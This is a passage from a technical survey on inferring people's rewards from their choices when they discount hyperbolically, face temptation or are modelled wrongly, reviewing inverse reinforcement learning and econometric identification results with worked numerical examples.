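At the start, the naive diner puts the probability of walking past the donut shop at 84 per cent. The actual probability at the door is 27 per cent, as the sophisticated diner predicts. The short route is therefore worth 2.37 to the naive diner and 1.89 to the sophisticated one, and the detour is worth 1.95 to both. The naive diner takes the short route on 70 per cent of days and the sophisticated diner on 47 per cent.

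An analyst can use a diner's route to estimate whether the diner is naive or sophisticated. If the analyst knows the rewards and initially considers the two types equally likely, one trip that ends at the donut shop raises the probability that the diner is naive to 60 per cent, and one detour raises the probability that the diner is sophisticated to 64 per cent.

### Inferring rewards, beliefs and discounting together

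Evans and colleagues' analyst knows much less than this. The unknowns are the reward from each restaurant, the diner's beliefs about which restaurants are open, k, η, and whether the diner is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. The researchers gave each unknown a uniform prior over a limited range, divided the ranges into a grid, and calculated the posterior probability of every combination.

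The unknowns constrain one another. If a naive diner heads for the cafe but stops at the donut shop, the cafe must be the better restaurant, because the diner set out for it, but not by enough to keep the diner walking past the donut shop. With the invented numbers and no random error, the cafe's later reward would have to be between about 2.7 and 7.5.

A detour also constrains the discount rate, k. A diner who cared little for the cafe would have gone straight to the nearest donut shop, and one who cared a great deal relative to k could have walked past the donut shop without stopping. If the longer route passes a noodle shop that is closed, the diner may instead have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The analyst then can't estimate how much the diner likes noodles without also estimating what the diner believed about the noodle shop.

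For the diner who ate twice at the donut shop and once at the cafe, the probability of preferring the cafe was 0.59, plus or minus 0.05. An analyst who instead treats the cafe visit as noise becomes much less certain about where the diner will eat next.

### Whether human judges agree

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with ordinary people's judgements. In their first experiment, 120 participants watched the diner go to the cafe twice and then rated four explanations of a new trip. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the trip that ended at the donut shop, and avoiding temptation highest for the detour.

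In the second experiment, participants had no such history and didn't know what the diner believed. Thirty-one of them explained the trip to the donut shop in their own words, and 40 explained the detour. They mentioned mistaken beliefs and simple preferences, such as liking that particular donut shop, more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation below these explanations, because temptation produces either route only within a narrow range of rewards.

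The third experiment showed 50 people the three meals and asked which restaurant the diner preferred. Evans and colleagues report that 54 per cent chose the cafe, and they compare this with the model's 0.59. The comparison is weak because their margin of 7 points either way includes an even split. The share of people who chose the cafe is also a different measure from the model's probability, since 50 people who each thought the cafe 59 per cent likely to be the diner's preference would all have chosen it.

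Agreement with human judges also would not show that an inference is correct, because people may share the model's mistakes. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

### Learning the discount curve from known rewards

Schultheis and colleagues address the reverse problem, in which the analyst knows the rewards and infers the discount curve from the times when a person switches from one action to another. The two actions are worth the same to the person at the moment of a switch, since the old one is worth more just before it and the new one just after. The algorithm starts with a guess at the curve, trains a neural network to calculate what each action is worth under that curve, and adjusts the curve to shrink the difference in value between the two actions at the recorded switch times.

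The day on which a person switches from taking money now to waiting for more can reveal their k. For example, a person who discounts only because a promise may not be kept might choose each day between $100 now and $110 a day later. As before, they trust the offer more the longer it lasts. If their k is 1 per day, they will start to prefer waiting on day 9. If they switch on day 5 instead, their k must be 0.2 per day.

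The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a saver decides when to spend income and when to invest it while the interest rate fluctuates. In the other, someone on a line can move towards a small reward nearby or a large one further off. The fit was still best near the true curve when the researchers added noise to the switching times. They have not yet applied the method to human choices.

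Their simulated people measure all delays from a fixed starting point and become more patient as time passes, which makes them resolute in Skalse and Abate's terms. A diner who gives in at the donut shop's door always measures delays from the present moment, so the method would need a different model of planning to fit that diner.

The usual discount curve, 1/(1 + kt), also fails over an infinite horizon. Its weights fall so slowly that a reward of 1 a day forever has infinite total value, so the person can't rank two such streams. Schultheis and colleagues therefore use 1/(1 + kt)^m with m > 1, which makes the total finite.

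### Two systems with different rewards

Reversals can also arise when nobody discounts hyperbolically. Peysakhovich, in *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2*, models a person as two systems that both discount exponentially. System 1 is fast and automatic, and system 2 is slow and deliberate. System 2 chooses, but it takes effort to depart from what system 1 would do:

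value of an action = r₂(action) − ψ × (r₁(system 1's favourite) − r₁(action))

The functions r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' rewards, and ψ (psi) sets the cost of self-control. In Peysakhovich's example, a donut gives system 1 a reward of 1 and system 2 a reward of −1, while a kale smoothie gives system 1 a reward of 0 and system 2 a reward of 1. If the snack is to be eaten now, the donut is worth −1 and the smoothie is worth 1 − ψ, so the person takes the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2.

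If the person chooses today what to eat tomorrow, each system discounts its own rewards. With daily discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the person picks kale for any ψ up to 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 therefore eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow.

Peysakhovich placed both foods on a grid, set ψ to 5, and simulated 50 noisy journeys from every starting square. An analyst who knew the true discount factors but assumed a single exponential discounter concluded that the person likes donuts. People who started near the donut ate it, and within the analyst's model only a positive reward could explain that. Given a choice between offering this person a donut or nothing, the analyst would offer the donut, even though system 2 values it at −1.

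Fitting the correct two-system model recovered that only system 1 likes donuts. The model has two versions, which differ in whether system 1 anticipates that system 2 will restrain it later. With anticipation, the person passes one square away from the donut, whereas a person without it loses utility to self-control at every step and keeps well away. Fitting the version with anticipation to people without it still gave the right order of preferences, but fitting the version without anticipation to people who have it gave the wrong order.

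The analyst can tell the systems' rewards apart only because their discount factors differ. In the version with anticipation, the person maximises the value of r₂ plus ψ times the value of r₁. If both systems had the same discount factor, this sum would equal the value of a single reward, r₂ + ψ × r₁, and the analyst could not use the journeys to separate r₁ from r₂. Peysakhovich gave the fitted models the true discount factors, so the experiment doesn't show how well an analyst could infer the rewards without knowing those factors.

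### Foresight that varies with the situation

People also neglect later rewards because they don't look far enough ahead. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, infer a reward function together with the number of steps a person plans ahead in each situation. Their model discounts rewards within the planning window by only 1 per cent per step, rather than hyperbolically, and uses a learnt estimate in place of everything beyond it.

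The program first learns one reward function and a separate way of acting for each planning depth. It then learns which mixture of depths best predicts the recorded actions in each situation. The depths ranged from 2 to 10 steps for a simulated street crossing, and from 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for overtaking on a simulated motorway.

Kim and colleagues compared the method with a standard one that assumes unlimited foresight, using episodes not used for training. Among 52 people crossing the street, their method correctly predicted 64.7 per cent of moves, compared with 54.9 per cent for the standard method. Among 47 drivers, it correctly predicted 71.8 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent. Measures of the inferred depth also correlated with participants' own reports of anxiety and impulsive movement.

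The reward function was consistent with the one the standard method learnt, which suggests that the gains in prediction came mainly from a better account of how participants planned, not from a different account of what they wanted.

### Different rewards behind the same choices

All these methods depend on priors or on facts that the analyst supplies, such as the rewards or the discount factors. Skalse and Abate asked what an analyst in an ideal position could infer from choices. This analyst knows the exact choice probabilities, the environment, the precision η, the discount function d, and whether the person is naive or sophisticated. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and every episode ends within a fixed number of steps.

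Let Q₁(s, a) and Q₂(s, a) be the values of an action under two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, calculated with the person's own discount function and their own prediction of what they will do later. Theorem 6 concerns sophisticated people and Theorem 7 naive people. For both, R₁ and R₂ produce the same choice probabilities if and only if

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s) for every state s and action a

where Φ (phi) is some function of the state alone. The reason is that the Boltzmann-rational rule depends only on differences between the actions available in the same state. Theorem 5 adds that a suitable R₂ exists for every Φ, so the data leave one number per state undetermined.

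The same is true under exponential discounting, but there the missing numbers don't affect which plan is best, as long as the discount factor and the environment stay the same. The other theorems cover what happens when an analyst applies the inferred rewards with a different discount function, for example to work out what a less impatient version of the person would do. Let f and g stand for the choice probabilities of any of the three types of agent, and let d₁ be the person's discount function and d₂ the new one.

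Theorem 8 applies unless d₁(t) = d₂(t) for every delay t up to the number of states minus one. There is then an environment in which every R₁ has a counterpart R₂ such that

f(R₁, d₁) = f(R₂, d₁) but g(R₁, d₂) ≠ g(R₂, d₂)

By Theorem 9, the same conclusion holds for almost every environment if the two functions differ at the first step (d₁(1) ≠ d₂(1)). The environment only has to contain one state, other than the end state, whose chance of coming next the person can change.

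Both theorems also apply when an analyst wants the best plan for an exponential discounter with factor δ. R₁ and R₂ can have different best plans under Theorem 8 unless d₁ is exponential with factor δ, and under Theorem 9 unless d₁(1) = δ.

The proof of Theorem 9 shows how to change the rewards without changing the person's choices. It adds x to the reward for entering a state that the person can influence, and subtracts x ÷ d₁(1) from the reward for anything the person does there. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, d₁(1) is 1/2. With an x of 14, the reward for buying a membership rises from −1 to 13, and the rewards for exercising and for going home from the gym each fall by 28. The choice at the gym stays the same because both rewards fall by the same amount. The choice at the start stays the same because the person discounts the later loss of 28 to 14, which the extra 14 cancels. Someone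 who didn't discount would count the 28 in full, so their total for buying and exercising would fall from 13 to −1, and staying at home would become the best plan.

### Two gym-goers with opposite interests

An analyst might reject that reward function, since few people would suffer a loss of 28 from anything they did at a gym. More ordinary rewards can cause the same problem. In the next table, Ann has the rewards from Skalse and Abate's example, which does not include Ben. Both are naive and discount by 1/(1 + t).

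| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying a membership | −1 | +1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | +2 |
| Reward afterwards | +30 | −6 |
| Reward for going home | 0 | 0 |
| Value of buying, at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted total, buying and exercising | +13 | −3 |
| Undiscounted total, buying and going home | −1 | +1 |

Ann, whose values are those of the original example, dislikes exercise but benefits from it later. Ben enjoys the purchase and the exercise but suffers afterwards, perhaps from a bad knee. At the gym, exercising is worth 2 − 6/2 = −1 to him. At the start, he plans to buy and go home, which is worth 1.

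If η is 1, Ann and Ben each buy a membership 73 per cent of the time and, once at the gym, exercise 27 per cent of the time, so we could not distinguish them with any amount of this data. Yet an adviser who wanted to correct for their impatience should encourage Ann to exercise and discourage Ben from exercising.

An exponential discounter with a δ of 0.5 would also treat the two sets of rewards differently, staying at home with Ann's and buying a membership with Ben's. Theorem 9 doesn't cover this case, because δ equals d₁(1). Theorem 8 allows for it, since the two discount functions differ at the second step, where the exponential one is 0.25 and the hyperbolic one is 0.33.

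If Ann and Ben were sophisticated, the analyst could distinguish them. Both would expect to go home from the gym, so buying would be worth −1 to Ann and 1 to Ben. But if Ben's reward for buying were also −1, their choices would again be identical.

The theorems show that such pairs exist, but not that both members of a pair are equally plausible. Evans and colleagues restrict the possibilities by giving each restaurant the same rewards in every episode, and a prior can rule out rewards that no one is likely to have. It is harder to rule out Ann or Ben this way, because there are people like both of them.

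### Observing the same choice from further away

More informative data can distinguish Ann from Ben. Suppose that, one step ahead, the analyst offers each of them a free, binding appointment to exercise. The appointment is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to Ann and 2/2 − 6/3 = −1 to Ben. Ann accepts 88 per cent of the time and Ben 27 per cent.

This is enough to recover all the rewards. Let e be the reward for exercising and f the reward afterwards, and let going home be worth 0. The choices at the gym reveal the value g, and the responses to the offer reveal the value v:

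e + f/2 = g

e/2 + f/3 = v

Solving these gives f = 12v − 6g and e = g − f/2. For Ann, g = −1 and v = 2, so f = 30 and e = −16. For Ben, f = −6 and e = 2. The reward for buying then follows from the choices at the start.

The multipliers of 12 and 6 also magnify sampling error. With 100 offers and 100 visits to the gym, the standard error of f is about 4 for Ann and 3 for Ben. These errors are small enough to tell a benefit of 30 from a harm of 6, but not to measure either precisely.

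This wouldn't work with an exponential discounter. The appointment would always be worth δ times the value of exercising at the gym, so the second equation would repeat the first. The analyst can separate the immediate reward from the later one because Ann's preferences change with distance in time.

### When the discount function is also unknown

So far the analyst has known the discount function. An analyst who doesn't know it can't even tell from the original data that Ann and Ben are inconsistent. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting can assign a reward of +1 to buying a membership, −1 to exercising and 0 to everything else. These rewards fit the choices perfectly for any δ, and they imply that Ann likes paying for a membership and has no reason to exercise.

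Economists have studied this problem in dynamic discrete choice models since the 1990s. As Abbring and Daljord explain in *Identifying the discount factor* (2020), a 2002 result by Magnac and Thesmar implies that choice data can't refute such a model unless the analyst adds exclusion restrictions. An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some feature of a situation changes what a person can expect later but not the reward they receive now.

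For example, two women may find a mammogram equally unpleasant but face different risks of cancer. If the woman at higher risk is more likely to go, the analyst can attribute the difference to the weight she gives the future. Abbring and Daljord find that with restrictions of this kind, in a model with a final period, the data generally narrow an exponential discount factor to a finite set of values. The equations involve powers of the discount factor, so they can have more than one solution.

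Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, took this approach further. Their model allows for present bias and for naivety, which means not fully foreseeing one's own present bias. They applied it to women's decisions about mammograms to find out how far present bias and naivety explain why many women don't get them, and they report evidence of both. Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi used similar restrictions in a study of households buying insecticide-treated bed nets in India.

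In the published version of their paper, Fang and Wang present a proposition that exclusion restrictions are generally sufficient to identify the model. *A Comment on “Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting”* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) shows that their definition of "generic" identification is so loose that a model can satisfy it even though the data never determine the model's parameters. Abbring and Daljord also find the proof incorrect and incomplete, and conclude that the proposition has no implications for identification. Fang and Wang's estimates may still be right, but the proposition doesn't rule out that another combination of rewards, present bias and naivety would fit the same decisions equally well.

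Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, obtain a more limited result for sophisticated people. With exclusion restrictions, the data usually identify β and δ but don't allow precise estimates of them. They explain that present bias appears mainly as preference reversals, which exclusion restrictions capture poorly. An exclusion restriction might compare two women on the day of an appointment, while detecting a reversal requires comparing one woman's choice on the day with her choice a month earlier.

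### Deadlines, history and commitment

A deadline can provide some of the missing information. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) proves that, in a model with a final period, β, δ and a sophisticated person's rewards can all be identified from how the person's choices change over time.

A simplified example shows how dates can help. On the last day there is no future, so choices depend on rewards alone. Suppose that on that day a person takes a small reward over nothing 73 per cent of the time and a large one over nothing 95 per cent of the time. With an η of 1, the rewards are worth about 1 and 3. On earlier days, the person chooses the large reward tomorrow over the small one now 65 per cent of the time, and the large reward in two days over the small one now 61 per cent of the time. The discount weights are therefore about 0.54 for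 one day and 0.48 for two. Dividing the second weight by the first gives a δ of about 0.9, and dividing the first weight by δ gives a β of about 0.6.

An exponential discounter with the same weight for a one-day delay would choose the large reward in two days only 47 per cent of the time. With 100 choices of each delayed kind, the analyst could probably reject exponential discounting. But the standard error of β would be about 0.18, even if the analyst knew the two rewards exactly. The analyst must also assume that the rewards are the same on every date. If the person enjoyed the small reward more on earlier days, the analyst would mistake this for discounting.

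In *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Schiraldi and Levy look for information about a person's time preferences in problems where past choices affect either the present options or how much the person values them. For instance, someone who stocked up on coffee last week has less reason to buy it today. Schiraldi and Levy study both exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

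Richer records can help too. Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, consider an automated adviser that is given a client's complete plan for dividing money between shares, bonds and spending at every level of wealth and every date. They give conditions under which this plan identifies both the client's utility functions and a discount function of almost any shape. However, the discount weights are tied to calendar dates, such as the year a child starts college, so the client has no present bias like Ann's and Ben's. The algorithm they analyse for actual records also assumes exponential discounting.

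None of these results determines whether a person is naive. Tsubota assumes sophistication from the start, as do Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov. Ann's binding appointment doesn't help, because its value doesn't depend on what she expects to do later. The analyst could let her choose between a binding appointment and a free visit to the gym that she can abandon at the door. If she is naive, she expects to exercise in both cases, values both at 2, and chooses the binding appointment half the time. If she is sophisticated, she expects to abandon the free visit, values it at 0, and chooses the binding appointment 88 per cent of the time.

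## Wrong models of the chooser, and attempts to learn the right one

An analyst can't check an inferred reward function against the real one, because nobody can directly observe what a person values. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) therefore used simulated people with known rewards and biases to measure how much worse the inference gets when an analyst assumes the wrong behavioural model.

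They measured log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the analyst ends up giving to the true reward function. It is zero when the analyst is certain and right, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. An analyst who ignores the choices and keeps an even prior over 64 candidates has a log loss of ln 64, or about 4.16, so an analyst with a higher log loss would have done better not to look at the choices.

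The lighter smoker from the first section shows how this can happen. This smoker prefers abstaining by 0.85 but smokes on seven days in ten because of a temptation of 1.7. Suppose the analyst starts with two equally likely candidates, a preference of 0.85 for abstaining and one of 0.85 for smoking, which gives a log loss of 0.69. After ten days, an analyst who allows only for random error gives the true preference a probability of 3 per cent, for a log loss of 3.4. An analyst who knows the strength of the temptation gives it 91 per cent, for a log loss of 0.1.

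### Treating a biased person as merely noisy

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. In each, leaving any of three states brought a reward, and each reward had four possible levels, giving 64 candidate reward functions. Some simulated people planned only a few steps ahead, some were optimistic about their chances, and some misjudged their control over events. Others followed simplified versions of prospect theory and hyperbolic discounting. The researchers recorded 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the exact posterior.

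When the researchers assumed all these people were Boltzmann-rational, the inferences were sometimes worse than the prior. Using the wrong model did far more harm than any of the biases did under the right model. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. An analyst who assumes they saw both concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

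Part of the damage probably comes from the high precision, η, which Chan and colleagues set to 10. Their analyst therefore treated mistakes as rare and drew strong conclusions from each choice. With a lower η, the analyst would have drawn weaker conclusions from the same wrong model.

An imperfect model of the chooser's bias can still help the analyst. In many cases, assuming the right bias at the wrong strength gave much better results than assuming random error. The same was true of confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon.

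### What a bias can reveal

Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make rewards easier to infer, provided the analyst models it correctly. Every bias except the one based on prospect theory had at least one setting at which the analyst learnt more than from a perfectly rational person. With 30 steps of data, the most informative people were optimists, followed by people who treated the possible results of an action as almost equally likely.

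A simulated driver shows why. The driver has one of four reward functions. An analyst who ignores the driving would consider them equally likely, which gives a log loss of 1.39. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars whichever reward function they have, so the analyst learns almost nothing and the log loss is 1.38. A driver who plans only three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if they care enough about speed. The log loss then falls to 0.69, equivalent to being unsure between two equally likely reward functions.

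Random error can help the analyst in much the same way as Ann's hyperbolic discounting did. Someone who always takes the better of two options reveals which one is better but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational person also reveals the size of the difference by how often they choose each option, if the analyst knows η.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. But they concede that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model of it, and they haven't tested the idea on real people.

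### Why these results don't settle the case of the two theories

The simulated "prospect bias" turns each reward r into log(1 + r) if it is a gain and −c × log(1 + |r|) if it is a loss, where c corresponds to λ. It has no probability weighting, and the reference point is always zero. A person with this bias behaves exactly like a rational person whose rewards are the transformed numbers, which may be why the bias never made the rewards easier to infer. Probability weighting produces behaviour that no rational person would show, such as the Allais pattern, so the full theory might give a different result.

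The hyperbolic version departs even further from the original. It uses a formula that Alexander and Brown proposed in 2010:

value now = (reward now + later value) ÷ (1 + k × later value)

The denominator contains the later value instead of the delay used in the usual curve. For a single reward R after t steps, working backwards gives a value of R ÷ (1 + ktR). Larger rewards therefore lose value faster, although Ruggeri and colleagues found that some people were more patient with larger sums.

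A person who follows this formula also never reverses a choice between two such rewards. The formula implies that

1 ÷ value = 1 ÷ R + kt

so delaying both rewards by the same time adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison. With a k of 0.001 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $99.10, and the person takes $100 today. If both payments are 30 days further away, the $100 is worth $25.00 and the $110 is worth $24.94, so they still choose the $100. These simulations therefore can't show how preference reversal affects reward inference.

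### How far a small error can spread

Since no behavioural model will be exactly right, it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging theorem and one reassuring one. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the predicted ones, which is zero if they are identical.

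The discouraging theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any record of choices and any limit on the divergence, however small, there could be a person whose behaviour stays within that limit but whose rewards the analyst gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two candidate reward functions. This holds even if every recorded action is the one the person was most likely to take.

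In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the unknown reward parameter determines whether low or high numbers are better. The person's reward favours low numbers, but they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. If the record contains only the choice of 1, the analyst wrongly infers that high numbers are better. The interval is so narrow that the person hardly ever picks a number inside it, which keeps the divergence small but also means that an analyst would hardly ever see such a record. In the proof, the bias falls on exactly the actions that the analyst recorded, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

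The reassuring theorem gives a limit on the average error:

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 ÷ c) × divergence

Here the divergence is an average over the situations the person meets, and c is a positive number that depends on how strongly choices respond to rewards. If choices hardly respond, c is small and the guarantee is weak. The theorem requires strong log-concavity, which means that if we plot the log probability of any action against the reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as c.

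Under log-concavity, an action can't become less likely as a reward rises and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues construct a small grid that violates this condition, because going up is the best move when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. An analyst who sees the person go up can't tell which range the parameter is in, and a slight error in the model might shift the inference from one range to the other.

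Ruling out such cases is not enough, because loss aversion can also violate the condition. Suppose a person with a λ of 2.25, a linear value function and an η of 1 can accept or refuse an outcome whose reward the analyst doesn't know. Just below a reward of zero, the logarithm of the probability of refusal falls at a rate of 1.125 as the reward rises. Just above zero, it falls at a rate of 0.5. The curve therefore bends upwards at the reference point, so the theorem doesn't cover this person, even though they become less likely to refuse as the reward rises.

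The smoker's choices satisfy the condition over a limited range of rewards. The Boltzmann-rational rule predicts that someone with this preference smokes on 30 per cent of days, but the real figure is 70 per cent, so the divergence is 0.34. If the reward difference lies between the two candidates, c is about 0.068 and the limit on the squared error is 10. The actual squared error, 2.9, is well within that limit, but the inferred preference still has the wrong sign. The theorem would guarantee the right sign only if the model predicted smoking on roughly 59 to 79 per cent of days.

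Hong and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the divergence itself for a person who is short-sighted because of a low discount factor. If there are two actions, rewards are at most 1, and the analyst assumes a δ of 0.99 when the truth is 0.9, the limit is 360. A model that gave each action a 50 per cent chance would never have a divergence above 0.69, so the limit is uninformative in this case.

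The experiments were more encouraging than these limits. In three simulated grids, Hong and colleagues inferred the reward for reaching a goal from the choices of simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated their chance of slipping. The error in the inferred reward rose steadily with the divergence between the analyst's model of the person and the true one. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. They treated this program as the true human. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the analyst's model came closer to the program.

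In both tasks, the analyst had to infer a single number, and the theorems assume that a correct model would identify the rewards uniquely. Skalse and Abate drop that assumption and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about discounting. They prove that if the analyst's discount factor differs even slightly from the person's, the standard behavioural models can't guarantee that the error in the inferred reward function will be below 0.5. They measure this error on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how differently the inferred and true reward functions rank plans.

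A tiny error in δ can matter when large rewards nearly cancel. Suppose a person with a δ of 0.9 accepts an offer worth 0.5 to them, and the analyst assumes a δ of 0.89. The choice fits a reward of 0.5 now with nothing later, but it also fits a reward of 89.5 now followed by −100 one step later, because 89.5 − 0.89 × 100 = 0.5. With the true δ, the second pair is worth −0.5, so an adviser who inferred those rewards would tell the person to refuse an offer that they want.

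This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues' experiments. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including those with huge rewards that offset each other, while the grids in the experiments had one unknown reward and nothing to offset it. An analyst can therefore tolerate some error in the discount factor if there are good grounds for restricting the candidate reward functions, but those grounds have to come from something other than the choices.

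Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any model in which choice probabilities vary smoothly with rewards, a small change in the probabilities can reverse the inferred preference. For example, someone who picks A over B 50.2 per cent of the time appears to prefer A, but would appear to prefer B if the figure fell to 49.8 per cent. This result is less worrying because the proof relies on reward functions that make people almost indifferent, which Skalse and Abate consider unlikely. They leave prospect theory and hyperbolic discounting for later work.

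### Letting the noise absorb the bias

A simpler remedy is to keep the Boltzmann-rational rule but estimate η instead of assuming a value for it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues fitted η to simulated people's choices on tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer unknown rewards. This worked better than setting η to 1 for simulated people who were short-sighted or who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It made no difference for optimists, partly because the best-fitting η changed from one reward function to another. Using the correct model of the bias often worked much better still.

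Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating η does more harm than underestimating it. The probability that a person picks an option that is worse by 2 is 12 per cent when η is 1 but only 0.005 per cent when η is 5. An analyst who assumes the higher value will reject the true reward function after one such mistake. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones whatever η the analyst assumes.

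Applied to the lighter smoker, this method would prevent the wrong conclusion without leading to the right one. If the analyst knew for certain that the person preferred abstaining and saw them smoke on seven days in ten, the best-fitting non-negative η would be zero. With an η of zero, further choices carry no information, so the analyst keeps the prior.

Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on seven people who navigated a grid with slippery controls and also compared pairs of routes. Fitting η improved the rewards inferred from the navigation but not those inferred from the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The researchers didn't test prospect theory or hyperbolic discounting.

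### Whether simplicity can separate rewards from biases

An analyst who accepts that people are biased may still assume the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an analyst who attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

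It would be better to learn the behavioural model from the choices, along with the rewards. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues explain that any reward function fits any choices if we combine it with a behavioural model that ignores rewards and outputs those choices.

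Choosing the simplest combination of preferences and decision process that fits the choices probably won't find the true one. Any combination that reproduces the choices must contain enough information to specify them, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the choices themselves. Several absurd combinations are almost that short: a person who values nothing and makes these choices automatically, a perfect maximiser who gets a reward of 1 for each observed choice and 0 for anything else, and a perfect minimiser with the opposite rewards. The true combination is probably longer than any of these, because it also specifies what the person would do if they wanted something else.

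For example, the smoker's choices determine only the sum of the preference for smoking and the temptation, which is 0.85. The simplest explanations set one of the two to zero, so the person either likes smoking and feels no temptation, or has no preference and smokes out of habit. The true explanation is less simple because both values are nonzero, with a preference of −0.85 and a temptation of 1.7.

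The argument depends on how we measure simplicity. If the language for describing people already contained the concept of temptation, the true combination could have a shorter description than its rivals. But that would be because the analyst had built knowledge of psychology into the language.

Observing the person in many environments rules out only some of the wrong explanations of their choices. An explanation that just lists the observed choices gets longer with each new environment, while a true account of the person does not, so an analyst who favours short explanations would reject the list after enough environments. But the analyst still can't rule out that the person has no real preferences and only acts like a hyperbolic discounter who likes vegetarian food. This description is about as long as the true one, because it only moves the preference into the behavioural model. As Shah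 and colleagues point out, the analyst also can't rule out a person who has the opposite rewards and minimises them.

The easiest premise to reject is that the analyst has only choices as evidence. If the analyst also knows what the person wanted on some occasions, a model of the person as minimising reward fails immediately, and a model that ignores rewards has to store a separate answer for each of those occasions.

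### Learning the behavioural model with a neural network

Shah and colleagues tried two methods of learning the behavioural model, both of which assume that the person plans in the same way in all similar environments. The first also assumes that the analyst knows the rewards in some of those environments. It trains a neural network to predict the person's behaviour from the known rewards, then keeps the network fixed and finds the rewards that best explain behaviour in the others. The second assumes instead that the person is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal person, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the real choices.

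The simulated people moved through random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had rewards or penalties. Some were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Each method had 8,000 examples, and the first method knew the rewards in 7,000 of them. The researchers then planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured what percentage of the maximum true reward this earned:

| Simulated person | Network, assuming optimal choice | Network, assuming Boltzmann-rational choice | Learnt network, some rewards known | Learnt network, no rewards known | Direct calculation, assuming near-optimal choice |
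|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Naive, with random error | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Sophisticated, with random error | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, both learning methods did better than the same network with a fixed assumption. But for hyperbolic discounters without random error, a direct calculation that ignored their bias did best. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy reduces performance more than learning the bias improves it.

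The rows with random error don't support that conclusion, because there the method with known rewards earned over 98 per cent and the direct calculation earned less than half. This comparison isn't fair either, because the direct calculation made no allowance for random error. To settle the matter, the researchers would have to add one that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice. The measure is also lenient, because an analyst who finds the best square can score well while misjudging all the others.

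The second method depends heavily on its starting point. Without the initial training on an optimal person, it earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards, it predicted 71 per cent of the naive person's moves. The method with known rewards, which had earned 91 per cent of the maximum, predicted 59 per cent. This is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, and it is a reason not to infer values from models like Centaur just because they predict choices well.

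Real people will rarely meet these requirements. Nobody has 7,000 examples of one person's choices with known rewards. Shah and colleagues also admit that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, as the evidence on loss aversion and present bias suggests.

Even when the rewards are known, researchers have to assume that participants care about them. A researcher can tell a participant that reaching a green square is worth 3 points, but can't make the participant want points. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their calibration tasks.

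### Combining choices with other evidence

Stated preferences are easier to obtain than known rewards. A smoker, for instance, may say that they would rather not smoke. But Chan and colleagues warn that biases may also affect what people report about their rewards, so the analyst needs to model what people say as well as what they choose.

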